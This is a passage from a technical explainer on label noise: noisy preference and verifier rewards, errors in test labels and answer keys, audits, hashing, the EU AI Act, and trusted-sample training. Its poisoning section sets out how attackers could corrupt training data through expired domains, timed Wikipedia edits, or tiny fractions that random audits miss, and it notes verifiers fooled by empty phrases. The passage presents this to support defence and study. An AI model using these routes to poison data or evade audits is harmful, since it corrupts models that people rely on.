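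These reversals did not depend on the answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes some comparisons more likely to be reversed than others, and reports that accuracy at picking the preferred answer dropped sharply for DPO and less for methods built to resist noise.

Errors in a reward model's training labels can spread to the language model it trains. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted the ratings in three datasets to high or low, reversed some of the training labels and left the test sets alone. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test ratings that the reward model's scores account for, was 0.087, 0.395 and 0.642 on the three datasets when training made no allowance for noise. Their method, which leaves out examples whose labels conflict with those of similar answers, raised it to 0.308, 0.461 and 0.772.

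Without a run on clean labels, these gains only suggest how much harm the noise had done. The effect on the language models was smaller. Pan and colleagues trained two language models with each reward model and had a third, DeepSeek-V3, judge the safety of their answers. On three safety tests, the better reward model raised the scores by one to five points out of 100.

Both experiments treat the existing labels as correct before reversing some of them, which is doubtful for some popular datasets. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model disagreed with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, two sets of human preferences. Reversing all of those labels produced better DPO models on both datasets, which suggests that more of the disputed labels were wrong than right. This is not proof, because a judge with the same preferences as the reward model would also favour the reversed labels. Pan and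 colleagues used a different statistical tool, which flagged 39% of HH-RLHF. When people can reasonably prefer different answers, such a figure includes contestable labels as well as wrong ones.

### Faulty rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the annotator with an automatic checker, called a verifier. The language model writes a group of answers to a problem, and the verifier scores each one by comparing it with an answer key or, for a program, by running tests. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts each score $R_i$ into an advantage:

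$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The score serves as an observed label, and it is wrong whenever the verifier or the answer key is wrong.

Verifiers can be wrong often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites cases in which they rejected up to 38% of correct answers, and others in which empty phrases such as "Let's solve it step by step" led them to accept 35% to 66.8% of wrong ones.

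*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a condition for the model to keep learning despite such errors. Let $J$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If $J$ is above zero, errors mainly slow learning, but if it is below zero, the model gets worse as training continues. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at zero. A verifier with both of the worst rates above would have $J = 0.62 - 0.668 = -0.048$, just below that boundary.

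If the verifier makes each kind of error with probability $p$, then $J = 1-2p$, the same factor by which random noise shrinks the differences between rules in Angluin and Laird's setting. This implies that training can withstand a lot of noise, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. With probability $p$, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. They then scored the model on 90 other problems with an accurate verifier, mainly by the share of tests its programs passed.

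The model scored 48.7 out of 100 before training and 89.0 after training with accurate rewards. Noise rates of up to 20% lowered the final score by less than one point. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% noise, 2.0 at 30%, and much larger at 40% and above. These estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematical problems with an answer key that contained errors. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with a correct key when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. They also tested real errors in the BIRD dataset, which pairs questions with database queries. They checked 600 of its examples by hand, corrected the faulty ones, and trained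 five models on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5–12% lower with the original version.

At a 10% noise rate, the two studies' results are closer than their titles suggest, since Plesner and colleagues' model lost 0.6 points. The most important difference between the studies is whether the errors repeat. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so at a 20% noise rate the answer 12 would earn its reward on four passes out of five, and the errors would tend to cancel. If the answer key instead lists 15, the model gets the wrong reward on every pass. The noise rate for that problem is 100%, whatever the average over the dataset, and further training reinforces the error. Zhu and Kang argue that practical verifiers mostly follow fixed rules, so their errors repeat too. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge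 that their artificial noise doesn't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

Two language models also served as verifiers, and their errors are more likely to be systematic. The trained model peaked at 0.871 with the 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with the 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with accurate tests. Each result comes from a single run, and the two verifiers differ in both how often they err and the kinds of error they make.

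It also matters whether errors reverse the scores of a whole group or of single answers. Reversing a whole group changes every advantage $A_i$ to $-A_i$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average signal is $(1-2p)A_i$, which is weaker but still points the right way when $p$ is below one half. Reversing a single score can create a false signal where there was none. If eight answers are all correct, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them, and reversing all eight leaves the scores equal. If only one score is reversed, that answer's advantage becomes −2.65 and the others' becomes +0.38, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer. At 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues' model finished at 0.883 when they reversed whole groups and 0.863 when they reversed answers separately. They ran the second version only twice, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

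A small loss of accuracy can also mean that training had little to add. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already do a good deal of mathematics, and a completely wrong answer key lowered its accuracy by only about 10% compared with a correct one. Zhu and Kang found that the wrong key was no better than a reward for merely putting the final answer in a box, so training on it had taught the model little beyond the expected format. Replacing the key's answers with random numbers left the model 6.7–27.8% less accurate than before training.

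Finally, some of the "wrong" labels in these experiments may be right, so even a study of label noise needs true labels to measure how much noise it has. Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. They then checked the whole set with language models and removed 16.4% of it.

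### When the test labels are wrong

All of these experiments score models against labels or tests that the researchers trust. In practice the test set often comes from the same source as the training set and has the same kinds of error. A model then loses marks for correct predictions and sometimes gains them for wrong ones.

For symmetric noise, the effect on the score follows from the two-class disagreement formula, with one change. When there are $K$ classes, a wrong prediction can also disagree with a wrong label. A given wrong class is the observed label with probability $\eta/(K-1)$, so a wrong prediction disagrees with probability $1-\frac{\eta}{K-1}$ instead of $1-\eta$. For a model with true error $e$, the observed error is then $(1-e)\eta + e\left(1-\frac{\eta}{K-1}\right)$, which simplifies to

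$$\text{observed error} = \eta + e\left(1-\frac{K\eta}{K-1}\right).$$

With ten classes and 20% noise, the bracketed term is about 0.778. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has an observed error of 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.778, or 23.9%, so it appears to be 76.1% accurate. A model with a true accuracy of 90% appears to be 72.2% accurate. The better model still ranks first, but the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3.9.

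The smaller gap is also harder to detect, because scores near 75% vary more by chance than scores near 95%. If each model were tested on its own random sample of items, telling the two models apart would take about 4.6 times as many items as with correct labels.

Someone who knows the noise rate can reverse the formula to recover the true accuracies. By the same formula, a perfect model would score 80%, so if a model scores 85% on a large test set, either it is reproducing some of the label errors or the assumption about the noise is wrong.

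### How uneven errors reverse a ranking

The calculation assumes that the labelling errors are spread evenly and unrelated to the model's mistakes. Suppose instead that half of the garden animals are foxes and half are cats, and that the volunteer labels 30% of the foxes "cat" but labels every cat correctly. One model mistakes 20% of the foxes for cats and gets every cat right. Another gets every fox right and mistakes 10% of the cats for foxes.

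| Model | True error | Observed error on foxes | Observed error on cats | Overall observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| Wrong about 20% of foxes | 10% | 38% | 0% | 19% |
| Wrong about 10% of cats | 5% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The 38% is made up of the foxes that the model gets right and the volunteer gets wrong (0.8 × 0.3 = 24%) and those that the model gets wrong and the volunteer gets right (0.2 × 0.7 = 14%). When both call a fox a cat, the model's mistake counts as a success, while every mistake about a cat counts as a mistake. The model with half the true error therefore ranks second, and a larger test set would make this wrong ranking more likely.

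Toner and Storkey prove that the best model is always ranked first only under symmetric noise, at a rate low enough that the true class remains the most likely label. For any other kind of noise, there is a set of models and a dataset for which the order is wrong. They also show that a best possible classifier stays first under any noise that leaves the most likely class unchanged, as the perfect model in the table does, but real comparisons are usually between imperfect models.

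Toner and Storkey also give an example in which the noisy score is badly misleading. They trained decision trees, which classify an item by a series of yes-or-no questions, on data with 42% pair-flip noise. Under this noise, an item keeps its true label 58% of the time and otherwise gets one particular wrong label. When they compared trees of different depths, the depth with the best score on noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. The noisy score is misleading here because predicting the wrong label that the noise introduces lowers an item's expected score by only 16 points, whereas predicting any other wrong label lowers it by 58.

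A model is especially likely to benefit from this if its training labels come from the same source as the test labels. If the volunteer usually labels foxes at dusk as cats, the model can learn this error from the training set and be scored as correct when it repeats the error on the test set.

### When annotators contradict each other

Some datasets have labels from two annotators for the same images, so researchers can estimate how much the labels limit a model's score without knowing which labels are wrong. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) does this for object detection, in which a model must draw a box around each object and name it. It defines "label convergence" as the highest score a model can reach when the test annotations contradict each other.

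The main dataset was LVIS, which has 1,203 object categories and a subset of 5,000 images annotated twice, by different people. The usual score for object detection is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right category and overlaps a reference box sufficiently. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For each category, the score combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of reference boxes that the model finds. mAP averages this score over all categories and over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%.

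Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treated one annotator's boxes as a model's predictions and scored them against the other's as the truth, swapping the roles at random. Across 1,000 random subsets of 500 images, the average score was 65.08 mAP, with a 95% interval of about 62.63 to 67.52. The best model at the time, Co-DETR, scored 66.8 on the same images. They concluded that the labels, rather than the models, had become the main constraint on LVIS.

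One of their examples shows how two careful annotators can fall so far short of 100. In a photograph of a kitchen, one annotator drew separate boxes around cupboards that the other combined. One included the drawer beneath a cupboard and the other left it out. One mistook a window for a cupboard. Only the last is clearly an error, and better instructions could have settled the other two differences.

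The estimate is a useful warning but not a strict upper limit. Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions and are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. They agree on 82% of the questions, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A perfect model would agree with each of them on 90%. Agreement between annotators can therefore understate the score that a good model could reach. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst add that a model could exceed their limit by learning the habits of whichever group of annotators labelled most of the images.

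The interval also applies to subsets of 500 images. If mAP behaves roughly like an average, the interval for all 5,000 would be about a third as wide, from 64.3 to 65.9, and Co-DETR would already be above it. On other datasets, the labels were clearly not what limited scores. For chest X-rays in VinDr-CXR, the best model scored 31.4 mAP, well below the estimated limit of between 44 and 50.

### Errors in answer keys

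Tests of language models often have an answer key instead of class labels. A key can contain a wrong answer, or only one of several right ones. The checker may also reject a right answer written in another form. Plesner and colleagues give the example of a program that compares answers character by character. It would reject $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$ if the key contained $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, although the two are equal.

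Audits have found many such faults. Zhu and Kang checked 600 BIRD examples and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. One author proposed each correction and another verified it, and they disagreed only twice. They also took a set of mathematical problems from Shao and colleagues' study, and GPT-5 Pro, a language model, found that the answer key omitted valid answers for 9.0% of them. That share is probably higher than in the full collection, because the set contained only problems on which a model's answer had failed to match the key.

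An audit that examines only a model's failures can find answer keys that reject right answers, but not those that accept wrong ones. Zhu and Kang mention SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, as an example of the second problem, because its tests don't cover enough of what a program should do.

The formula for symmetric noise can be adapted to answer keys. When the possible answers are almost unlimited, a model will rarely match a wrong key by accident, so the observed error is close to $\eta + e(1-\eta)$. Suppose a test has 500 questions and 25 of them have wrong keys. A model that is truly right 80% of the time will appear to fail about 120 questions, but in about one in six of those failures the model's answer will be right and the key wrong. A model that is right 99% of the time will appear to fail about 30, including all 25 with wrong keys, so improving it further can remove only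 the other five. A score well above 95% would be a bad sign, since a model could reach it only by giving the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

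## Checking a dataset against a trusted sample

Zhu and Kang could count the faults in BIRD only because they had worked out better answers to compare with the existing ones. Anyone who checks a dataset needs a baseline, but people use "clean baseline" to mean two different things. One is an earlier copy of the data, which shows whether anything has changed since the copy was made. A dataset can match that copy exactly and still contain hundreds of foxes labelled "cat". The other is a sample that experts have carefully relabelled, which shows how often the labels were wrong in the first place.

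### Comparing the data with an earlier copy

The usual tool for this comparison is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single pixel of a photograph produces a completely different string, and with a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The owner of a dataset can publish the hashes of its files, and anyone who downloads the files later can recompute the hashes and compare them.

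*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed why large image datasets need such checks. Many of these datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it can put different images at the listed addresses. For each of the ten datasets studied, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images. One of them, COYO-700M, had taken nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release anyone with $1,000 could buy the domains that hosted 0.1% of its images.

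To prevent this, the maintainer computes a hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$ when first collecting it, and publishes the hash beside the address. A user who later downloads an image $x_i'$ from that address discards it if $H(x_i')$ differs from $h_i$. Six datasets adopted such hashes after Carlini and colleagues wrote to their maintainers. But the hashes only help people who check them. Two older collections of faces already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

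Strict checking also discards much good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, since websites often resize or re-encode their images. A search for domains that had changed owners and altered their images found only one, and its new owner was serving advertisements. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a harmful image whose hash matches the original's.

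Government agencies now recommend the same procedure. *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that curators attach hashes to the raw data and that users check them at download. It also recommends that whoever revises the data digitally sign the revision. Signatures matter because someone who can replace a file may also be able to replace its published hash. They also help users tell corrections from tampering, since correcting one label changes the hash of a label file just as sabotage would.

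A matching hash proves that a file is the one the maintainer recorded, not that its contents are true. If the garden volunteer typed "cat" beside a fox before the list was hashed, the list will still match its hash with the mistake in it. The hashes must also cover both the inputs and the labels. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a set of more than five billion captioned images, published hashes of the image addresses and captions but not of the images. Hashing only the images would also be insufficient, because someone could change every label without changing the hashes.

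The recorded copy may already contain the sabotage. Developers train language models on snapshots of Wikipedia. The site takes these twice a month, copying its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert a falsehood shortly before the snapshot reaches a page. Moderators may revert the page within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the falsehood, and the corrupted text will pass a check against any hash made from that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have corrupted 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, assuming no other obstacles, such as a limit on the rate of edits. A delay helps more than a hash. Holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' reversions would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold.

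General crawls of the web have no trusted first copy to hash. The NSA suggests accepting an image and its caption from such a crawl only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to corrupt many sites, but a mistake that sites had copied from one another would still pass. The NSA also advises organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it until there is infrastructure for establishing trust.

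### Relabelling a random sample

Someone has to look at the items to find out whether their labels are right. Nobody can look carefully at a million, so auditors need to draw a random sample. The first 2,800 photographs from the garden camera could be a poor sample because they might all date from June, when the evenings are light and foxes are easy to recognise.

Near-duplicates cause a subtler problem because their labels are not independent. Suppose the camera takes ten almost identical photographs each time an animal passes, and the volunteer gives all ten the same label. The auditors would learn little more from checking all 2,800 labels in 280 such bursts than from checking 280 separate photographs. If they calculated an interval as if the 2,800 labels were independent, it would be about three times too narrow.

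It is best to record a hash of the dataset before drawing the sample, so that any later change can be detected. Someone who knows in advance which items the auditors will inspect can leave those alone and corrupt the rest.

Two experts then label every sampled item, working from a written definition of the task. Neither should see the observed label or the other's answer, because people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. If the two disagree, a third expert decides, or all three discuss the item until they settle it, a step known as adjudication. In Zhu and Kang's check of BIRD, the second author had already seen the first one's proposed correction, so their near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

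Adjudication can remove most of the experts' errors. Suppose the question is whether an animal is a fox, and each expert is wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts will disagree on 5.8% of items. If a third expert decides those, the final answers will be wrong only 0.26% of the time. Assuming independence makes this figure optimistic, because experts tend to mislabel the same blurred photographs.

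### How much a sample can show

If experts find a share $\hat p$ of wrong labels in a random sample of $n$ items, an approximate 95% interval for the noise rate of the whole dataset is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. With 224 wrong labels among 2,800 items, the estimate is 8% and the interval runs from 7% to 9%.

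Rearranging the formula gives the sample size needed for a chosen margin. To estimate a rate near 8% to within one point, the auditors need $1.96^2 \times 0.08 \times 0.92 / 0.01^2$, or about 2,800 items. A margin of half a point takes four times as many. The required sample also grows with the error rate, up to a rate of 50%, because $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ does. Labels from a single CIFAR-10N worker are wrong about 18% of the time, so estimating the error rate of similar labels to within one point takes about 5,700 items.

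The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset. The same precision takes about 2,200 items from a dataset of 10,000 and about 2,820 from a dataset of a million.

The formula fails when the experts find no errors, because it then gives an interval of zero width. We can instead find the noise rate above which such a clean sample would be surprising. At a noise rate $p$, the chance of drawing 300 correct labels is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is just under 1%, so a clean sample of 300 bounds the noise rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound for a clean sample is roughly three divided by the sample size. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

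A bound of 1% may be reassuring if errors are accidental, but a dataset of a million items could still contain 10,000 wrong labels, and an attacker may need far fewer. If someone has corrupted 250 of the million, each random draw misses them with probability 0.99975, so an audit of 1,000 items misses all of them with probability $0.99975^{1000}$, or about 78%.

| Items checked | Margin at an 8% noise rate | Upper bound if every label is right | Chance of missing all 250 corrupted items in a million |
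|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.3 points | 3.0% | 98% |
| 300 | ±3.1 points | 1.0% | 93% |
| 1,000 | ±1.7 points | 0.3% | 78% |
| 2,800 | ±1.0 point | 0.11% | 50% |
| 12,000 | ±0.5 points | 0.025% | 5% |

Some attacks need to corrupt only a tiny fraction of a dataset. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, altering 1,000 of some 400 million images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. An audit would have to cover about 1.2 million images to have a 95% chance of including even one altered image.

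Even if an audit sample includes a planted error, the auditor may not recognise it as planted. If 8% of the labels are wrong by accident, auditing 1,000 items will reveal about 80 errors, and a planted one would look like the others.

Auditors do much better if they have some reason to suspect where an attacker would strike. If all 250 corrupted photographs are among 5,000 taken near the henhouse, then 5% of the henhouse photographs are corrupted, and a random sample of 59 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one corrupted photograph.

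### What the checking costs

With two experts who are each wrong 3% of the time, a sample of 2,800 items takes 5,600 labels and about 160 decisions by a third expert. Wei and colleagues paid online workers a base rate of $0.03 for ten images, and at that rate the judgements would cost about $17. But the sample needs better labels than those workers would provide. If specialists charge $100 an hour and spend two minutes on each judgement, the work would take about 190 hours and cost about $19,000. Halving the margin of error would raise the cost to about $77,000.

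Medical images, such as DRTiD's retinal photographs, are an obvious case for paying specialists to check labels. When a task needs less expertise, it can be practical to check many more labels carefully. The part of Clothing1M that Xiao and colleagues corrected by hand is about 25 times as large as the sample needed in the 8% calculation.

The auditors can nearly halve the work by calling in a second expert only when the first disagrees with the dataset. At an 8% noise rate, about 295 of the 2,800 items need a second expert, and about 80 of those need a third. The total falls from about 5,800 judgements to about 3,200, and the expected estimate of the noise rate is 7.9%. This approach is risky when the first expert is likely to make the same mistakes as the original annotators, because nobody rechecks those items.

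The checked items can be useful after the audit, as test questions for annotators or as a guide for training.

### How a trusted sample misleads

The calculations above treat the experts' final answers as the truth. If a single expert who is wrong 3% of the time audits yes-or-no labels with a true noise rate of 8%, and the expert's errors are independent of the label errors, the expert will disagree with 10.5% of the labels (by Diochnos's disagreement formula, with the expert's errors as the noise). The estimated noise rate is then 2.5 points too high, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. If the expert tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, the estimate can be too low, because their shared mistakes look like correct labels.

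Some disagreements have no right answer, so an adjudicator can't settle them. Suppose that among 2,800 items the experts find 168 plain errors and 112 labels that they can't settle. The noise rate is 6% if all the unsettled labels count as right and 10% if they all count as wrong. Reporting both figures is more honest than forcing a decision on each item. In this example, the gap between them is wider than the margin of sampling error.

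A sample of the whole dataset gives little information about label errors in rare classes. If 1% of items carry the label "fox", a sample of 2,800 contains about 28 of them. Even if all 28 are right, as many as 10% of the fox labels in the dataset could be wrong. An average error rate can also be badly misleading about a single class, as in Clothing1M, where one class has mostly wrong labels.

The usual remedy is to draw a separate sample for each observed label and weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose that, of 10,000 garden photographs, 9,000 are labelled "cat" or "dog" and 1,000 are labelled "fox". The auditors draw 300 from each group and find 12 errors in the first and 90 in the second. Pooling the two samples would give a noise rate of 17%, which is too high because fox labels make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the dataset. The correct estimate is 0.9 × 4%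 + 0.1 × 30%, or 6.6%.

Even when auditors sample each label separately, the sample for one label can't reveal members of that class that carry another label. In the earlier example, where 12 of the 20 wolves were labelled "dog", auditors who check all eight photographs labelled "wolf" will find no errors. The mistakes are among the photographs labelled "dog". There may be many of these, so finding the mistakes takes a large sample or some way to pick out the photographs that look like wolves.

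Trusted samples also go out of date. A sample from the summer shows nothing about a volunteer who joined in the autumn, or about the darker photographs that the camera takes in winter. The NSA's guidance treats such changes in the data as normal and recommends regular checks. It also suggests that a gradual decline in performance is more likely to be natural and an abrupt one more likely to be malicious, but this rule of thumb should carry little weight. One of the guidance's own examples of natural change is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be abrupt, and a patient attacker could corrupt the data slowly. An attack on a few chosen items might not affect overall performance.

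Finally, the auditors must assume that the sample itself is genuine. Someone who can alter the experts' labels, or choose the experts, can make a corrupted dataset look clean. Hashes and signatures can show that the labels haven't changed since an expert signed them, but not that the expert was competent or honest. A second panel could check the first, but this would cost more and require trusting the second panel.

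### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this checking a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people remotely by biometric traits. Under *Article 10* (European Commission consolidated text), these systems' training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must have suitable practices for labelling and cleaning the data, state what the data are meant to measure, and identify gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance. *Recital 67* (Mishcon de Reya copy) makes clear that the standard includes the labels.

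The qualification "to the best extent possible" is important because no sample can show that a large dataset is free of errors. Article 10 sets no maximum noise rate and does not require a relabelled sample. A developer could sensibly document the effort with an audit that has a stated margin of error, but the audit would not settle whether an 8% noise rate is acceptable for a particular use.

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's copy of the original Act, covers the finished system. Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use, so errors in the test labels can distort the declared figure. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, it must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

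None of these duties applies yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Lawmakers amended the Act partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply were late.

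## Training with the help of a trusted sample

After an audit, the dataset's owners have a few hundred or a few thousand items with carefully checked labels, which can also guide training on the rest. They can use these items to estimate how the errors arise, to weight each training item, or to reject batches of data that make the model worse. Each of these methods has to beat the much simpler method of training the model directly on the trusted items.

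### Passing predictions through a transition matrix

A classifier gives each class a probability. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the observed label. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the observed label, so ordinary training pushes the model towards predicting the volunteer's mistakes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, 2018) avoid this by converting the model's prediction of the true label into a prediction of the observed one before computing the loss.

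Suppose the volunteer labels 80% of foxes "fox" and 20% "other", and labels 10% of other animals "fox" and 90% "other". The rows of the transition matrix are then (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). If the model gives a photograph a 0.7 chance of showing a fox and a 0.3 chance of showing another animal, the predicted probability that the volunteer labels it "fox" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, and the probability of "other" is 0.41. Training compares (0.59, 0.41) with the volunteer's label, but the model's prediction for the animal itself is still (0.7, 0.3).

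The correction matters most when the model is confident. If it is 99% sure that a photograph shows a fox and the volunteer typed "other", the ordinary loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. With the correction, "other" has a probability of 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.207 and the loss is 1.6, so memorising the mistake reduces the loss by much less. The method can work even when most foxes are mislabelled. If the row for foxes were (0.4, 0.6), the best explanation for a group of similar photographs with 40% "fox" labels would be that they all show foxes, because other animals get that label only 10% of the time. The method fails completely only if the two rows are identical.

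To estimate the matrix, Hendrycks and colleagues first train a network on the untrusted data, so that it learns to predict observed labels, mistakes included. They then run it on the trusted items and average its predictions for each true class:

$$\hat C_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x \in A_i} \hat p(\tilde y = j \mid x),$$

where $A_i$ is the set of trusted items whose true class is $i$. Finally, they train a new network on everything, applying the correction to the untrusted items only. It is important to average the probabilities and not just count the top predictions. If the first network gives every trusted fox an 80% chance of being labelled "fox", its top prediction is always "fox", and a count would show no errors at all.

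A single matrix averages over easy and hard items, so the trusted sample should contain both. If the sample contained only daytime photographs, the correction would be far too weak for photographs taken at dusk.

In their 2018 experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues averaged each method's error over noise strengths from zero to 100%. With a tenth of the labels trusted, the average errors were:

| Data | Noise | Trusted items only | All data, no correction | Loss correction |
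|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric | 31.3% | 31.9% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pair-flip | 31.3% | 53.2% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric | 67.3% | 48.4% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pair-flip | 67.3% | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Symmetric | 26.2% | 25.8% | 22.3% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Pair-flip | 26.2% | 47.8% | 22.0% |

These gains are large, but a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, or 500 per class, and the artificial errors came from the same kind of matrix that the method estimates. The gains were smaller when a weak classifier supplied the labels, so that the errors depended on the image. About 60% of those CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, and the correction reduced the error rate from 28.3% to 26.9% with 500 trusted images and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 5,000. The correction can increase the error rate when there are very few trusted items. On a set of house numbers with symmetric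 noise and 1% of labels trusted, the average error rate was 28.1% with the correction and 25.5% without it.

### Weighting each training item

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, weight each training item by whether learning from it would lower the loss on the trusted sample, without modelling the errors.

A network learns in small steps. At each step, training takes a batch of items, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the network's adjustable values $\theta$ raises the loss fastest) and moves $\theta$ a little the other way. Ren and colleagues add a trial step, in which the loss $f_i$ of each item is multiplied by a weight $\epsilon_i$:

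$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha \nabla \sum_i \epsilon_i f_i(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. All the weights start at zero. The method then works out how fast the trusted loss $L$ would fall if each weight grew:

$$u_i = -\frac{\partial L(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{\partial \epsilon_i}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = \alpha\, \nabla L(\theta)\cdot\nabla f_i(\theta).$$

This value is positive if the item and the trusted sample pull the network in similar directions, and negative if they pull in opposite ones. The method sets negative values to zero, scales the rest to add up to one, and uses the results as weights in the real step. If three photographs have values of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A fox labelled "cat" will usually pull against the trusted foxes and so get a weight of zero in that step. Recalculating the weights at every step requires extra passes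 through the network, which make training take about three times as long.

Ren and colleagues tested reweighting on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and 1,000 trusted images. Ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy, and further training on the trusted images (fine-tuning) raised this to 78.7%. Reweighting reached 86.9%, but random weights, which used no trusted images, reached 86.1%, so little of the gain came from the trusted sample. They suggest that random weights make it harder for the network to overfit.

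Random weights did much worse, at 69.5% accuracy, when all the mislabelled images were assigned to a single class. Reweighting reached 86.7% on this task with only ten trusted images per class. An ordinary network that stopped training early and was then fine-tuned on the same trusted images reached 85.2%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where reweighting reached 59.3% and the fine-tuned network reached 55.2%.

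Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two methods over all their noise settings on CIFAR-10 and found an average error of 27.3% with reweighting and 6.9% with their own method, loss correction. On CIFAR-100, reweighting did worse than no correction. They were testing a rival's method on their own networks, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but there is good reason to expect some gap. Reweighting can only ignore a wrong label, whereas loss correction can use the matrix to extract information from it. If every fox is labelled "cat" and every cat "dog", reweighting has nothing useful left, but loss correction can use the matrix to recover the true labels perfectly.

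### Rejecting batches that do harm

A spam filter learns from the mail it receives, so anyone who can send mail can supply it with training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) warn that attackers may exploit the filter's ability to adapt. Members of the same group proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests how each email affects training and leaves out those that do a lot of harm.

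The same test works for a batch of photographs. The owners train one model on a base set and another on the base set plus the suspect batch, then score both on the trusted sample. If the second model is worse by more than a chosen margin, they reject the batch.

This takes a lot of computation because every batch needs its own training run. Testing 100,000 photographs takes 1,001 runs in batches of 100, or 100,001 runs one at a time. A small base set reduces the computation in each run, but a batch that changes a small model may have little effect on a large one, and vice versa. Larger batches reduce the number of runs, but rejecting one discards more good data.

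The test also misses small harms. Suppose a batch raises the true error from 5.0% to 5.2%, which means 52 mistakes instead of 50 on 1,000 trusted photographs. If one of the two models is right and the other wrong on 20 of those photographs, chance alone could easily produce a gap of eight or nine mistakes. A margin wide enough to avoid rejecting good batches would therefore accept this one, and fifty like it would lower accuracy by ten percentage points if their effects added up.

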